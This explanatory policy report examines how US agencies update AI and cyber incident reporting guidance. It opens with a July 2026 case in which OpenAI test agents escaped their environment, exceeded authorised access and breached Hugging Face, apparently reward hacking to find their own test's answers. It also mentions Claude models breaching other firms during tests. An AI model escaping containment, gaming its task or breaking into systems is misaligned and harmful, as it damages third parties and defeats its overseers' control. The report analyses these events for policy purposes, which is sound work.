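# How governments keep AI incident reporting guidance up to date

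## What AI reporting guidance is and why it goes out of date

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying an authority when an AI system has caused harm or broken a limit that its operator set for it. Governments explain how to do this in texts that range from binding statutes to voluntary advice on a web page. The term "reporting guidance" covers any of these texts from which a developer or user can learn which incidents to report, to whom, when and with what information. Most of the texts are only a few years old, but the systems they deal with change from month to month. An incident at two AI companies in July 2026 showed how wide the gap between the texts and the systems had become.

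### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could attack computer systems. It ran them as AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but some of them got out from 8 July onwards. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the agents had been looking for the solutions to their own test. An internal research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the activity.

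Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It had informed law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but did not know whose model the system used.

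OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about different activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that alert the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week. OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That is accurate for the 19 July alert, but OpenAI learned of the link to the breach by exchanging information with Hugging Face.

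OpenAI listed earlier warnings in a technical report on 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to the same evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led responders to an administrator-level compromise of an internal software service. They took the service offline and told its vendor about the flaw the next day. They resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

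At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour and published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's own report. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which took part in the attack. But Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both earlier alerts. OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

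Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, mention a similar admission by Anthropic, a rival developer, that its Claude models had broken into three other firms' systems during tests of their cyber skills. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says the public learned of the recent cases from outside researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms' own announcements. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in existing reporting duties. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, though OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

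### The parts of a reporting instruction

Usable reporting guidance must specify who has to report, which incidents count, how soon to report them, to whom, with what information, and what protection the reporter gets. For example, Merken and Scarcella explain that a US securities rule requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company and its finances. Confidentiality does not apply because the purpose is to make this information public to the market.

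Each of these choices is harder for AI incidents. Deciding who must report is difficult because different organizations may hold different parts of the information. In July, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, while OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done. A duty on developers alone would have produced no report on the breach before 20 July, because OpenAI did not know until then that it had anything to report. Laws usually further limit who must report with a coverage threshold, a condition such as the amount of computation used in training that determines which developers or models the duty covers.

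A section below covers the reporting threshold, which is the condition that makes a report due. A deadline consists of a number of days and an event that starts the clock, and the choice of event matters as much as the number of days. If the clock starts when the incident happens, a company can miss the deadline before it knows about the incident. If it starts when the company finds out, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The securities rule starts the clock later still, when the company decides that the incident is material. Shortening the deadline is useful only up to a point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will lead to premature and unreliable reports. A common solution in cybersecurity is a short first notice followed by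 a fuller report.

Who receives a report affects whether anyone sends it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that systems serve either to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them, and rarely do both. Few people will report voluntarily if their reports go straight to an agency that can issue fines. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for the two purposes.

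The same point supports protecting those who report. Protection can mean anonymity, confidentiality towards the public, or a safe harbour, which promises lighter or no penalties for those who come forward early. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for AI developers. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve for reports, and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it. The July incident shows why, since Hugging Face could not have completed a form that required the model's name on the day it went to the police.

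### Harm and near misses

Reporting thresholds come in two broad types. A harm-based definition makes a report due once something bad has happened: an injury, a loss above some sum, a breach of personal data. A wider definition adds near misses, events that did not become incidents but could easily have done so. (Usage varies. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and place them one step below harm events on a scale that starts with hazards, the flaws in a system that make an incident possible.)

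The two types of definition give very different results for the July timeline. On 27 June nothing outside OpenAI had been damaged, and on 5 July the damage was to OpenAI's own research environment. A harm-based definition that counts only injury or loss outside the company covers neither event, so the first report falls due after the break-in at Hugging Face. A definition that includes near misses almost certainly covers 5 July and arguably covers 27 June. US law is mostly harm-based. Merken and Scarcella found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

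GovAI would legally require companies to report near misses, and would include events during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should be reported voluntarily, because broad criteria for mandatory reporting bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings freely. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the companies that would have to report. It published its brief in May, two months before the breach.

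The objection about volume is serious, because an AI laboratory runs an enormous number of tests and models misbehave in many of them. But the July case counts against keeping near-miss reporting voluntary. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the communication between agents meant, and people do not volunteer reports about things they have not recognised as important. A legal duty to report only "significant" near misses would have the same problem. A duty would have worked on 5 July if it had specified something responders could observe, such as a model under test gaining administrator rights on a system outside its task. The Forum itself asks for definitions specific enough to apply consistently, and legislators could write a near-miss rule that way.

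The drawback of specific definitions is that they go out of date faster. A list of observable model behaviours describes what models could do when it was written, whereas a general term like "serious harm" will still mean something in ten years.

### Three kinds of change

The July 2026 breach illustrates a change in capabilities. Agents found and exploited previously unknown software flaws with no person directing the attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. More than one company's models have this skill. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. By autumn the effect had reached routine software maintenance. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin,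 2026) previewed a speech of 3 November by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne's figures included more than a thousand vulnerabilities patched in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

This kind of change makes the definition of a reportable event obsolete. Guidance that treats AI harm as a bad answer given to a user, or as misuse by a person with bad intentions, has no category for a system that leaves its test environment when nobody asked it to. US federal guidance had no term for this until October 2026, when it adopted "control incident". Parts of the report form also go out of date, because questions about the attacker's identity and motive have no obvious answer when the attack came from a test run.

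Changes in deployment affect a different part of the guidance, the rules on who must report. Three such changes overlapped in 2026. First, developers were using powerful models internally well before release, or with no release planned, as with the prototype behind the July breach. A reporting duty that begins when a model goes on the market doesn't cover that period. Second, agents came into mass use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that an agent system Meta released in September soon had over four million users. Third, capable models that anyone can download and run on their own machines were becoming more common. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself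 from device to device.

Developers cannot see what happens with a model once others have downloaded it, so a law that requires only developers to report depends on people who may not know about an incident. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to all the companies that adapt, host and use a model. They also object to laws that use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models are covered, because the danger of an agent depends on its autonomy, its setting and the tools it can reach. They are right about the danger, but a developer knows the amount of computation before release, whereas autonomy and setting become clear only after somebody has built something with the model. Switching to their criteria would therefore measure risk better but make it harder for companies to tell whether the law applies to them.

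US aviation offers a precedent for spreading the duty to report. Wei and Heim describe at least eight separate voluntary programmes that the regulator runs for different groups of employees, from pilots to airport staff. They also cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, and at least ten others contribute. Some reports are duplicates, but these often add details missing from the first.

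The third change is in how hostile people use AI. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that attackers had become faster and more persistent while their costs fell, largely because they could combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Three weeks earlier, officials were still saying that experts saw no rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly found flaws. The two statements are about slightly different things, but the official assessment of the threat still changed within a month, which is less time than most agencies need to revise a document.

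The NCSC added that the weaknesses under attack were old ones and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, so the definition of a cyber incident still works fairly well. The deadline is a bigger problem, because a forgotten key that once lay unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes, and a report that arrives after four business days is of little use to the next target. The agency also named six frameworks and remarked that "different tools come and go", so forms that list attack tools by name go out of date too.

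AI also helps organizations investigate the incidents they report, which makes shorter deadlines more realistic than they used to be. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first rejected the requests because their safety filters did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a downloadable model on its own machines. A smaller victim without that option would need the longer deadline.

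### Who can change the text

How quickly a government can correct an outdated instruction depends on which document contains it. The times below are rough estimates based on ordinary practice in the US federal government. Political urgency can shorten them, and lawsuits can lengthen them.

| Layer | Who can change it | Rough time | What it usually fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Months to years | Who must report, the basic definition, penalties |
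| Regulation | An agency, after public consultation | Often a year or more | Detailed thresholds, deadlines |
| Guidance | An agency, with or without consultation | Weeks to months | Examples, interpretation of unclear terms |
| Form | An agency, often with outside clearance | Days to many months | The content of the report |
| Web page | Agency staff | Hours to days | Addresses, contacts, links |

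A US federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions generally needs approval from the White House budget office, with two rounds of public comment. Adding a field to a reporting form for the name of the AI model can therefore take longer than rewriting the guidance that explains the field. Agencies can sometimes use existing powers to order particular companies to report, which avoids the full procedure for a regulation.

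Each layer is bound by the ones above it. If a statute limits reports to physical injury, guidance can explain what counts as an injury but cannot add near misses. The definition of an incident and the list of who must report go out of date as AI capabilities and deployment change, yet they tend to be in the statute, which is the slowest layer to revise. Voluntary schemes avoid this problem because an agency can invite new kinds of reports at any time. After the July breach, any agency with a voluntary channel could have announced within a day that it welcomed reports about test agents leaving their environment. Requiring OpenAI to report an alert like that of 27 June is harder. An agency could do so by order if its existing powers allow it. Otherwise the government would need a new regulation, or a new statute if the existing one covers only harm.

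## US cyber incident reporting in a guide, a rule and an expiring law

The United States was collecting reports on computer break-ins long before anyone asked for reports on AI, so its older cyber texts are the first to apply to an event like the Hugging Face breach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, publishes SP 800-61, a voluntary guide to handling incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 ("the 2022 Act") will require companies in essential sectors to report attacks once the responsible agency finishes the rule that puts the duty into effect. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act"), which keeps expiring, protects companies from legal trouble when they voluntarily share details of an attack.

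### The guide: SP 800-61

NIST's advice on incident response dates back to SP 800-3 in 1991, according to Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. NIST replaced that document with SP 800-61 in 2004, then revised the new guide in 2008 and again on 6 August 2012 (revision 2). Revision 3 followed on 3 April 2025, almost twelve years and eight months later. NIST had published a draft on 3 April 2024 and spent the final year on consultation and redrafting.

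No legal obstacle caused the delay. Companies can use or ignore SP 800-61, and NIST can revise it without a vote in Congress or a formal rulemaking. But NIST also had no deadline for revising it. Another NIST document, version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, seems to have prompted revision 3. NIST published the framework, a general scheme for managing cyber risk, in February 2024 and released a draft of the guide rebuilt around it within six weeks.

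Revision 2 described incident response as a loop: prepare, detect and analyse, contain and recover, learn lessons, then prepare again. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the text of revision 3, explains why NIST dropped this model. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and other organisations often need the lessons before recovery is over.

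NIST therefore rewrote the whole guide. It replaced the loop with the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and shifted the focus from handling incidents to making incident response part of overall risk management. The details of incident handling change so often, and vary so much between organisations, that NIST considered it "no longer feasible to capture and maintain that information in a single static publication".

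NIST's advice on reporting is correspondingly general. It recommends that organisations follow established procedures on what to report, to whom and when, and comply with the notification laws for their sector, location and customers. It notes that new notification laws appear frequently. For contacting the police and regulators, it refers organisations to the criteria in their own response plans. This advice hardly goes out of date, because an instruction to follow current law stays correct when the law changes. But it offers little help to someone who has just found an intruder and wants to know whom to call.

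To make up for some of the lost detail, NIST moved most of the guide's links to a project page on its website, which it can update without issuing a new edition. Links can change every few months, and the guide took a year to get from draft to final text. Other agencies could easily do the same, but it would only help a little, because most of what AI makes obsolete isn't links. NIST could hardly use the page to change the guide's recommendations, because a web page can change overnight, without the chance to comment that readers get on a draft publication.

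The document, for instance, still uses a definition of an incident that NIST took from a 2014 federal statute. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or one that violates (or is about to violate) laws or security policies. This definition suits AI agents surprisingly well, because the part about security policies doesn't require an attacker. It arguably covers what happened at OpenAI on 5 July, when agents under test took over an internal software service, and the word "imminently" extends the definition to some near misses. But all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give begin with an attacker doing something, so a responder who goes by them will look for a hostile outsider.

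### AI incidents that the guide does not fit

In July 2025, less than four months after revision 3 came out, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to work with industry to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia. Two NIST officials gave the opening talk, in which they asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient and proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

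One category, called AI cybersecurity incidents, covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data, or feeding it inputs that make it act against its operator's instructions. The other, called AI-induced incidents, covers harm from misuse or malfunction. Misuse includes a state using many accounts with an AI provider to mount cyberattacks. Malfunction includes hallucinations, chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted.

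SP 800-61 fits attacks on AI fairly well, because they are attacks on computer systems. It was never meant for cases such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, where nobody has broken into anything. Ordinary cyber incidents in which AI takes part fall between the two. Nelson, the lead author of revision 3, distinguished three roles for AI: the victim of an attack, a deceiver (such as by writing better phishing messages), and a force multiplier that can run a whole campaign by itself. Only the victim's role clearly fits the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance, and what advice would suit the guide's current readers when only the attacker uses AI. Revision 3 is written without assuming that defenders have any AI of their own.

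His question about examples had an answer two months later. For Hugging Face, the July breach was a cyber intrusion of the kind SP 800-61 has always dealt with. For OpenAI it was a malfunction, and a good example of reward hacking, since the agents were after the solutions to their own test. So the two companies would have followed different guidance for the same event, and Hugging Face could not have known this at the time. (One of its staff, Ian Reynolds, had sat on the workshop's panel about responsibilities for AI agents, according to NIST's agenda.)

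The earlier alerts are even harder to classify. The working definition for attacks on AI keeps the old definition's clause on jeopardising a system but drops the clause on violating security policies, which best covers what happened on 5 July. The working definition for misuse and malfunction requires that the AI system caused harm, and Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. An agent that breaks its developer's rules and does limited damage inside the developer's own network could fall outside both definitions. NIST can still change these definitions, which were only drafted for a workshop. If it doesn't, the new guidance will handle near misses less well than the 2014 statute does.

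NIST published the workshop's findings as Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November in a bulletin titled *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, which became the US government's official name for AI in September 2026, after the workshop. Areas for future work include updating SP 800-61 and creating resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also wants to work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing, and to clarify how responsibilities are divided among those who develop, deploy and use a model.

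The bulletin gives no date for the new edition. In May, Raunak and Cihon had planned to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and, separately, to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. If NIST keeps the two separate, revising SP 800-61 will mostly improve the part that already works. In October, without waiting for the new edition, NIST joined NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out voluntary practices for agents that exceed their operators' limits. It builds on revision 3 without changing that revision's text.

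### The rule: the 2022 Act

A guide cannot require anyone to report an incident. Congress decided to require reports of cyberattacks after the compromise of SolarWinds network software, which came to light in December 2020, and the ransomware attack that stopped the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions fears of attacks connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022.

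The Act requires a covered organisation that suffers a serious cyber incident to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. The organisation must also report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. But Congress left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the Act covers, and nobody has to report until those definitions take effect.

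Congress gave CISA two years, until 15 March 2024, to propose a rule, and then 18 months from the proposal's publication to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, so the final rule was due in October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and aimed for May 2026. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reports that officials then indicated they would adjust the process because of a backlash from industry.

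The backlash was about the size of the scheme. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 affected organisations in 16 sectors. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. In February 2026 CISA asked for more views on scope and burden and scheduled online town halls for 9 March to 2 April. A funding lapse then shut down part of the Department of Homeland Security, and CISA postponed the meetings. In July it expected to finish by September.

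CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By early December the Act was more than four years and eight months old, the proposal was 32 months old, and the final rule was 14 months overdue. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA. Everyone else may report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they send from public disclosure.

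CISA's proposed definition of a reportable incident still works despite the delay. It is based mainly on the effect on the victim, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality or a disruption of operations, and a break-in has the same effect whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. The 72-hour reporting deadline is now less suitable. Like the four business days in the securities rule, it is too long to help an AI-assisted attacker's next target. CISA cannot shorten it, because the Act forbids the agency to require reports any earlier. Congress left the definitions to a rule but set the deadline in the statute, which is the hardest layer to change.

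Putting the duty on the victim also limits what the government would learn about AI. If the rule had been in force in July and had covered Hugging Face, CISA would within three days have received a report of an intrusion by an unknown agent. OpenAI would have had no duty to report the breach as a victim. It would have had to report its own agents' behaviour on 5 July only if it was a covered organisation and the damage was substantial enough.

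CISA has limited room to fix this in the final rule. US courts expect a final rule to follow from the proposal the public commented on, and an agency that adds something nobody could have foreseen risks losing in court. The 2024 proposal is about victims of cyberattacks, so a duty on AI developers to report their agents' escapes would be hard to defend as an extension of it, and CISA would probably need to propose that duty separately. The long delay has therefore given the agency little chance to update the rule, and most of the extra time went on arguments about scope and burden that would have arisen even if AI had not changed.

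Meanwhile, CISA improved the part of the system that it could change by itself, its web form for reporting incidents. It introduced a new version on 9 November, based on comments received over the years. Mascellino writes that the form now asks whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and has people describe what they saw using terms from ATT&CK. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains and updates about twice a year. Using an outside catalogue serves much the same purpose as NIST's web page of links, because MITRE can describe a new technique without any change to the government's rules. CISA did not say whether companies will use this form once reporting becomes mandatory.

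An attack by somebody else's agent fits easily under the category of hacking techniques. But a company whose own test agent has taken over one of its servers would have to decide whether to report that as hacking or as an insider threat, and either answer could mislead the analyst who reads the report.

### The expiring law: the 2015 Act

The rule's slow progress makes voluntary sharing more important. In its slides for the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished sharing from reporting. Sharing is a continuous exchange in several directions, meant for learning and prevention. A report is a formal one-way notice, usually from a company to an authority, made within a set time after an incident. The Forum warned against sharing schemes in which taking part accidentally triggers a duty to report, which would give companies a reason to stay silent.

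The 2015 Act is the main US law on sharing information about cyber threats. It authorises companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government. An indicator is a technical detail that helps others recognise an attack, such as the address of a server that controls malicious software. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, including claims under antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an exchange between competitors as collusion. The protection does not cover the incident itself. If OpenAI had shared indicators with other firms in July, the Act could have protected it from lawsuits over the sharing, but not from lawsuits over the damage its agents had done.

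Congress set the Act to expire after about ten years, on 30 September 2025. Renewal had support in both parties and both chambers, but Congress did not pass it in time. Since then, the Act has been in force only while temporary spending laws extend it.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force under the original text |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
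| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law for the rest of the fiscal year |
| To 11 December 2026 | Extended on 2 September, before the previous date had passed |

The US cyber information-sharing law now expires on 11 December 2026, following its latest extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A stopgap bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

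The dispute blocking a longer renewal is about the past conduct of CISA, the agency, and has little to do with what the Act says. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has insisted on an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Act is often called CISA too, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. The Trump administration wants a plain renewal but has not been able to get one.

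#### What the lapses did to sharing

There is little evidence on this, and it doesn't show a collapse in sharing. The best comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more, and that the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cyber policy questions.

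Daniel thinks the uncertainty has deterred firms that never joined, though he is less able to observe them than established sharers. He offers no figures for either group. Figures that isolate the effect of the first lapse would be hard to get, because it covered the same period as a government shutdown that would have reduced contact with federal agencies anyway. Daniel also noticed that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that NIST was adding context to only some of the vulnerabilities it lists, but he attributed both changes to smaller budgets and staff.

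A short lapse might do little damage, because companies that already share information have contracts, habits and their lawyers' approval in place, and they may expect Congress to restore the protection. A company considering whether to start has to get that approval for the first time, under a law that may expire in ten weeks. If this is right, the lapses mainly affect newcomers, which may well include AI developers and companies like Hugging Face that host their models.

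#### Renewal and the definitions

Business groups now cite AI as a reason to renew the information sharing law. On 1 November, 35 groups asked the leaders of the armed services committees to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill. They warned that AI systems can find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", so defenders need the legal certainty to exchange information just as fast (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The extension is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version.

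Congress can renew the Act without updating it. Peters has introduced two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other would have renamed the programme and covered sharing that took place during the first lapse. A House bill by Andrew Garbarino would also extend the Act through 2035, with selected changes to the text. His committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but the full House has not voted on it.

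Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the existing text, to give lawmakers time to write a version for AI. He thinks the present definitions could cover much of what companies need to share, but wants to add terms for attacks such as distillation, in which somebody sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. It isn't obvious how to classify such an attack. Raunak and Cihon listed one form of distillation as misuse of AI, while Daniel would treat it as a cyber threat. The law could then protect a developer that warns competitors about an attack the federal incident guide does not cover.

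His proposal makes more sense than a clean ten-year renewal if Congress would use the time to revise the law. A clean renewal would keep definitions from 2015 in place until 2035, even though attackers and the systems they attack have changed greatly since 2015. But the past year gives little reason to expect a revision. Congress could have changed the definitions with each short extension, and each time it changed only the expiration date. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of Peters's clean ten-year extension, is likely to lead the committee.

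President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The members adopted no rule and created no new protection, and companies' existing protection was due to expire 29 days later.

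### Speed, legal force and continuity

Official procedures explain little about how fast these three texts changed. NIST could have revised its guide in any year after 2012 but took more than twelve years, because no event or deadline made it urgent. Congress passed the 2022 Act within a year of the pipeline attack, despite its reputation for slowness. The rule has been the slowest part of the Act's scheme, even though it had a statutory deadline. Missing that deadline neither put the rule into effect nor ended CISA's power to finish it.

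Legal force explains some of the difference. A company that dislikes SP 800-61 can ignore it, so it has no reason to fight the next edition. Hundreds of thousands of organisations would have to obey the rule, which gave them good reason to contest its scope and CISA good reason to listen. Agencies that want a binding duty on AI developers would probably face similar disputes. There are far fewer frontier developers, which should shorten the argument, but a duty that covered everyone who hosts or adapts a model would again affect a very large number of organisations.

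When a new text is delayed, what applies in the meantime matters at least as much as the delay. Revision 2 of the guide stayed available until revision 3 replaced it, and although its advice was old by 2024, much of it was still good. CISA still accepts voluntary reports while the 2022 rule is pending. The 2015 Act's protection, however, stops on the expiry date even if no replacement is ready. Congress could have avoided this by letting the old protections continue until it had voted on new ones. Instead, a company that found an AI agent in its systems in October 2025 had to decide whether to warn others without the protection it would have had a month earlier.

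## The US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

On 29 June 2021, the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles that partly or wholly drive themselves. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) is a vehicle safety measure, but in practice it is also a reporting law for one kind of AI. The binding duty took effect within weeks and covered any crash a company heard about from the tenth day after it received the order. By contrast, CISA has been working on its cyber reporting rule since 2022, and no private company has to follow it yet. NHTSA has amended its order three times, mostly to reduce what companies must report.

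### Driver assistance and automated driving

The order takes its categories from SAE, an engineering society that grades driving automation by level. For the order's purposes, driver assistance means Level 2, where the car can steer and control its speed at the same time but the driver must stay fully engaged. Many ordinary new cars have it. Automated driving covers Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all of the driving in at least some circumstances. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the level of driverless taxis, nobody has to be ready as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system would work everywhere.

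Every version of the order has required more reports on automated driving than on driver assistance. NHTSA's reason is that an automated system does the whole driving task without a driver's involvement.

The order requires carmakers, equipment and software makers, and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. It covers prototypes on public roads, so a company cannot avoid reporting by saying a vehicle is only being tested. Matias and Zhang want duties for AI agents to be spread in a similar way.

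The reporting period begins when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice so broadly that even an unverified allegation in a news report or lawsuit counts. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets no extra time once a crash has reached the press or the courts, but it still avoids reporting a crash that it never hears about.

### Why an order was faster than a regulation

US vehicle safety law allows NHTSA to require reports from any person "by general or special order". The agency's chief counsel could therefore sign the order and serve it on a list of named companies without the public consultation that a regulation needs. Violations still carry penalties under the statute, which in 2021 were up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

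The drawback is that the order binds only the companies on the list, which numbered 106 in May 2026. A new developer has no duty to report crashes until NHTSA serves it with the order.

NHTSA also needed the White House budget office to approve the paperwork. NHTSA (2021) requested emergency approval on the day it issued the order and received it the next day, but only for six months. To keep collecting reports after that, it needed approval through the normal procedure, which includes public comment. This procedure greatly affected the order's later history because it gave companies and safety groups a regular opportunity to ask for changes.

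### The four versions

The original order covered crashes in which the system had been in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies had one calendar day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, led to a tow or involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to file an updated report on the tenth day. For automated driving, companies also had to report every other crash that caused any damage or injury, by the 15th of the following month. Companies with nothing new to report had to file a monthly form saying so.

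In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2021), prepared for the budget office that December, NHTSA explained why it needed the crash reports. Its older early-warning rules gave it only quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, and only if somebody had alleged a defect. Those reports did not show whether the car had any automation. NHTSA wanted to hear about crashes soon enough to send investigators. The order was to last three years, until 29 June 2024.

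NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect on 12 August 2021, 44 days after the original was issued. It replaced a PDF form with a web form and kept the same expiry date. NHTSA stated that the thresholds and the required information had not changed.

The next amendment took much longer. By December 2021, NHTSA had learned from five months of reports that prompt notice was most valuable for the more serious crashes, where it was most likely to send a team. It decided to allow five days for reports of crashes that involved only a tow or an air bag. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) pointed out that the change was still not in force in January 2023. The budget office approved a three-year extension of the paperwork on 6 March 2023, and NHTSA issued the amendment 30 days later. It took effect on 15 May, more than 16 months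 after the decision.

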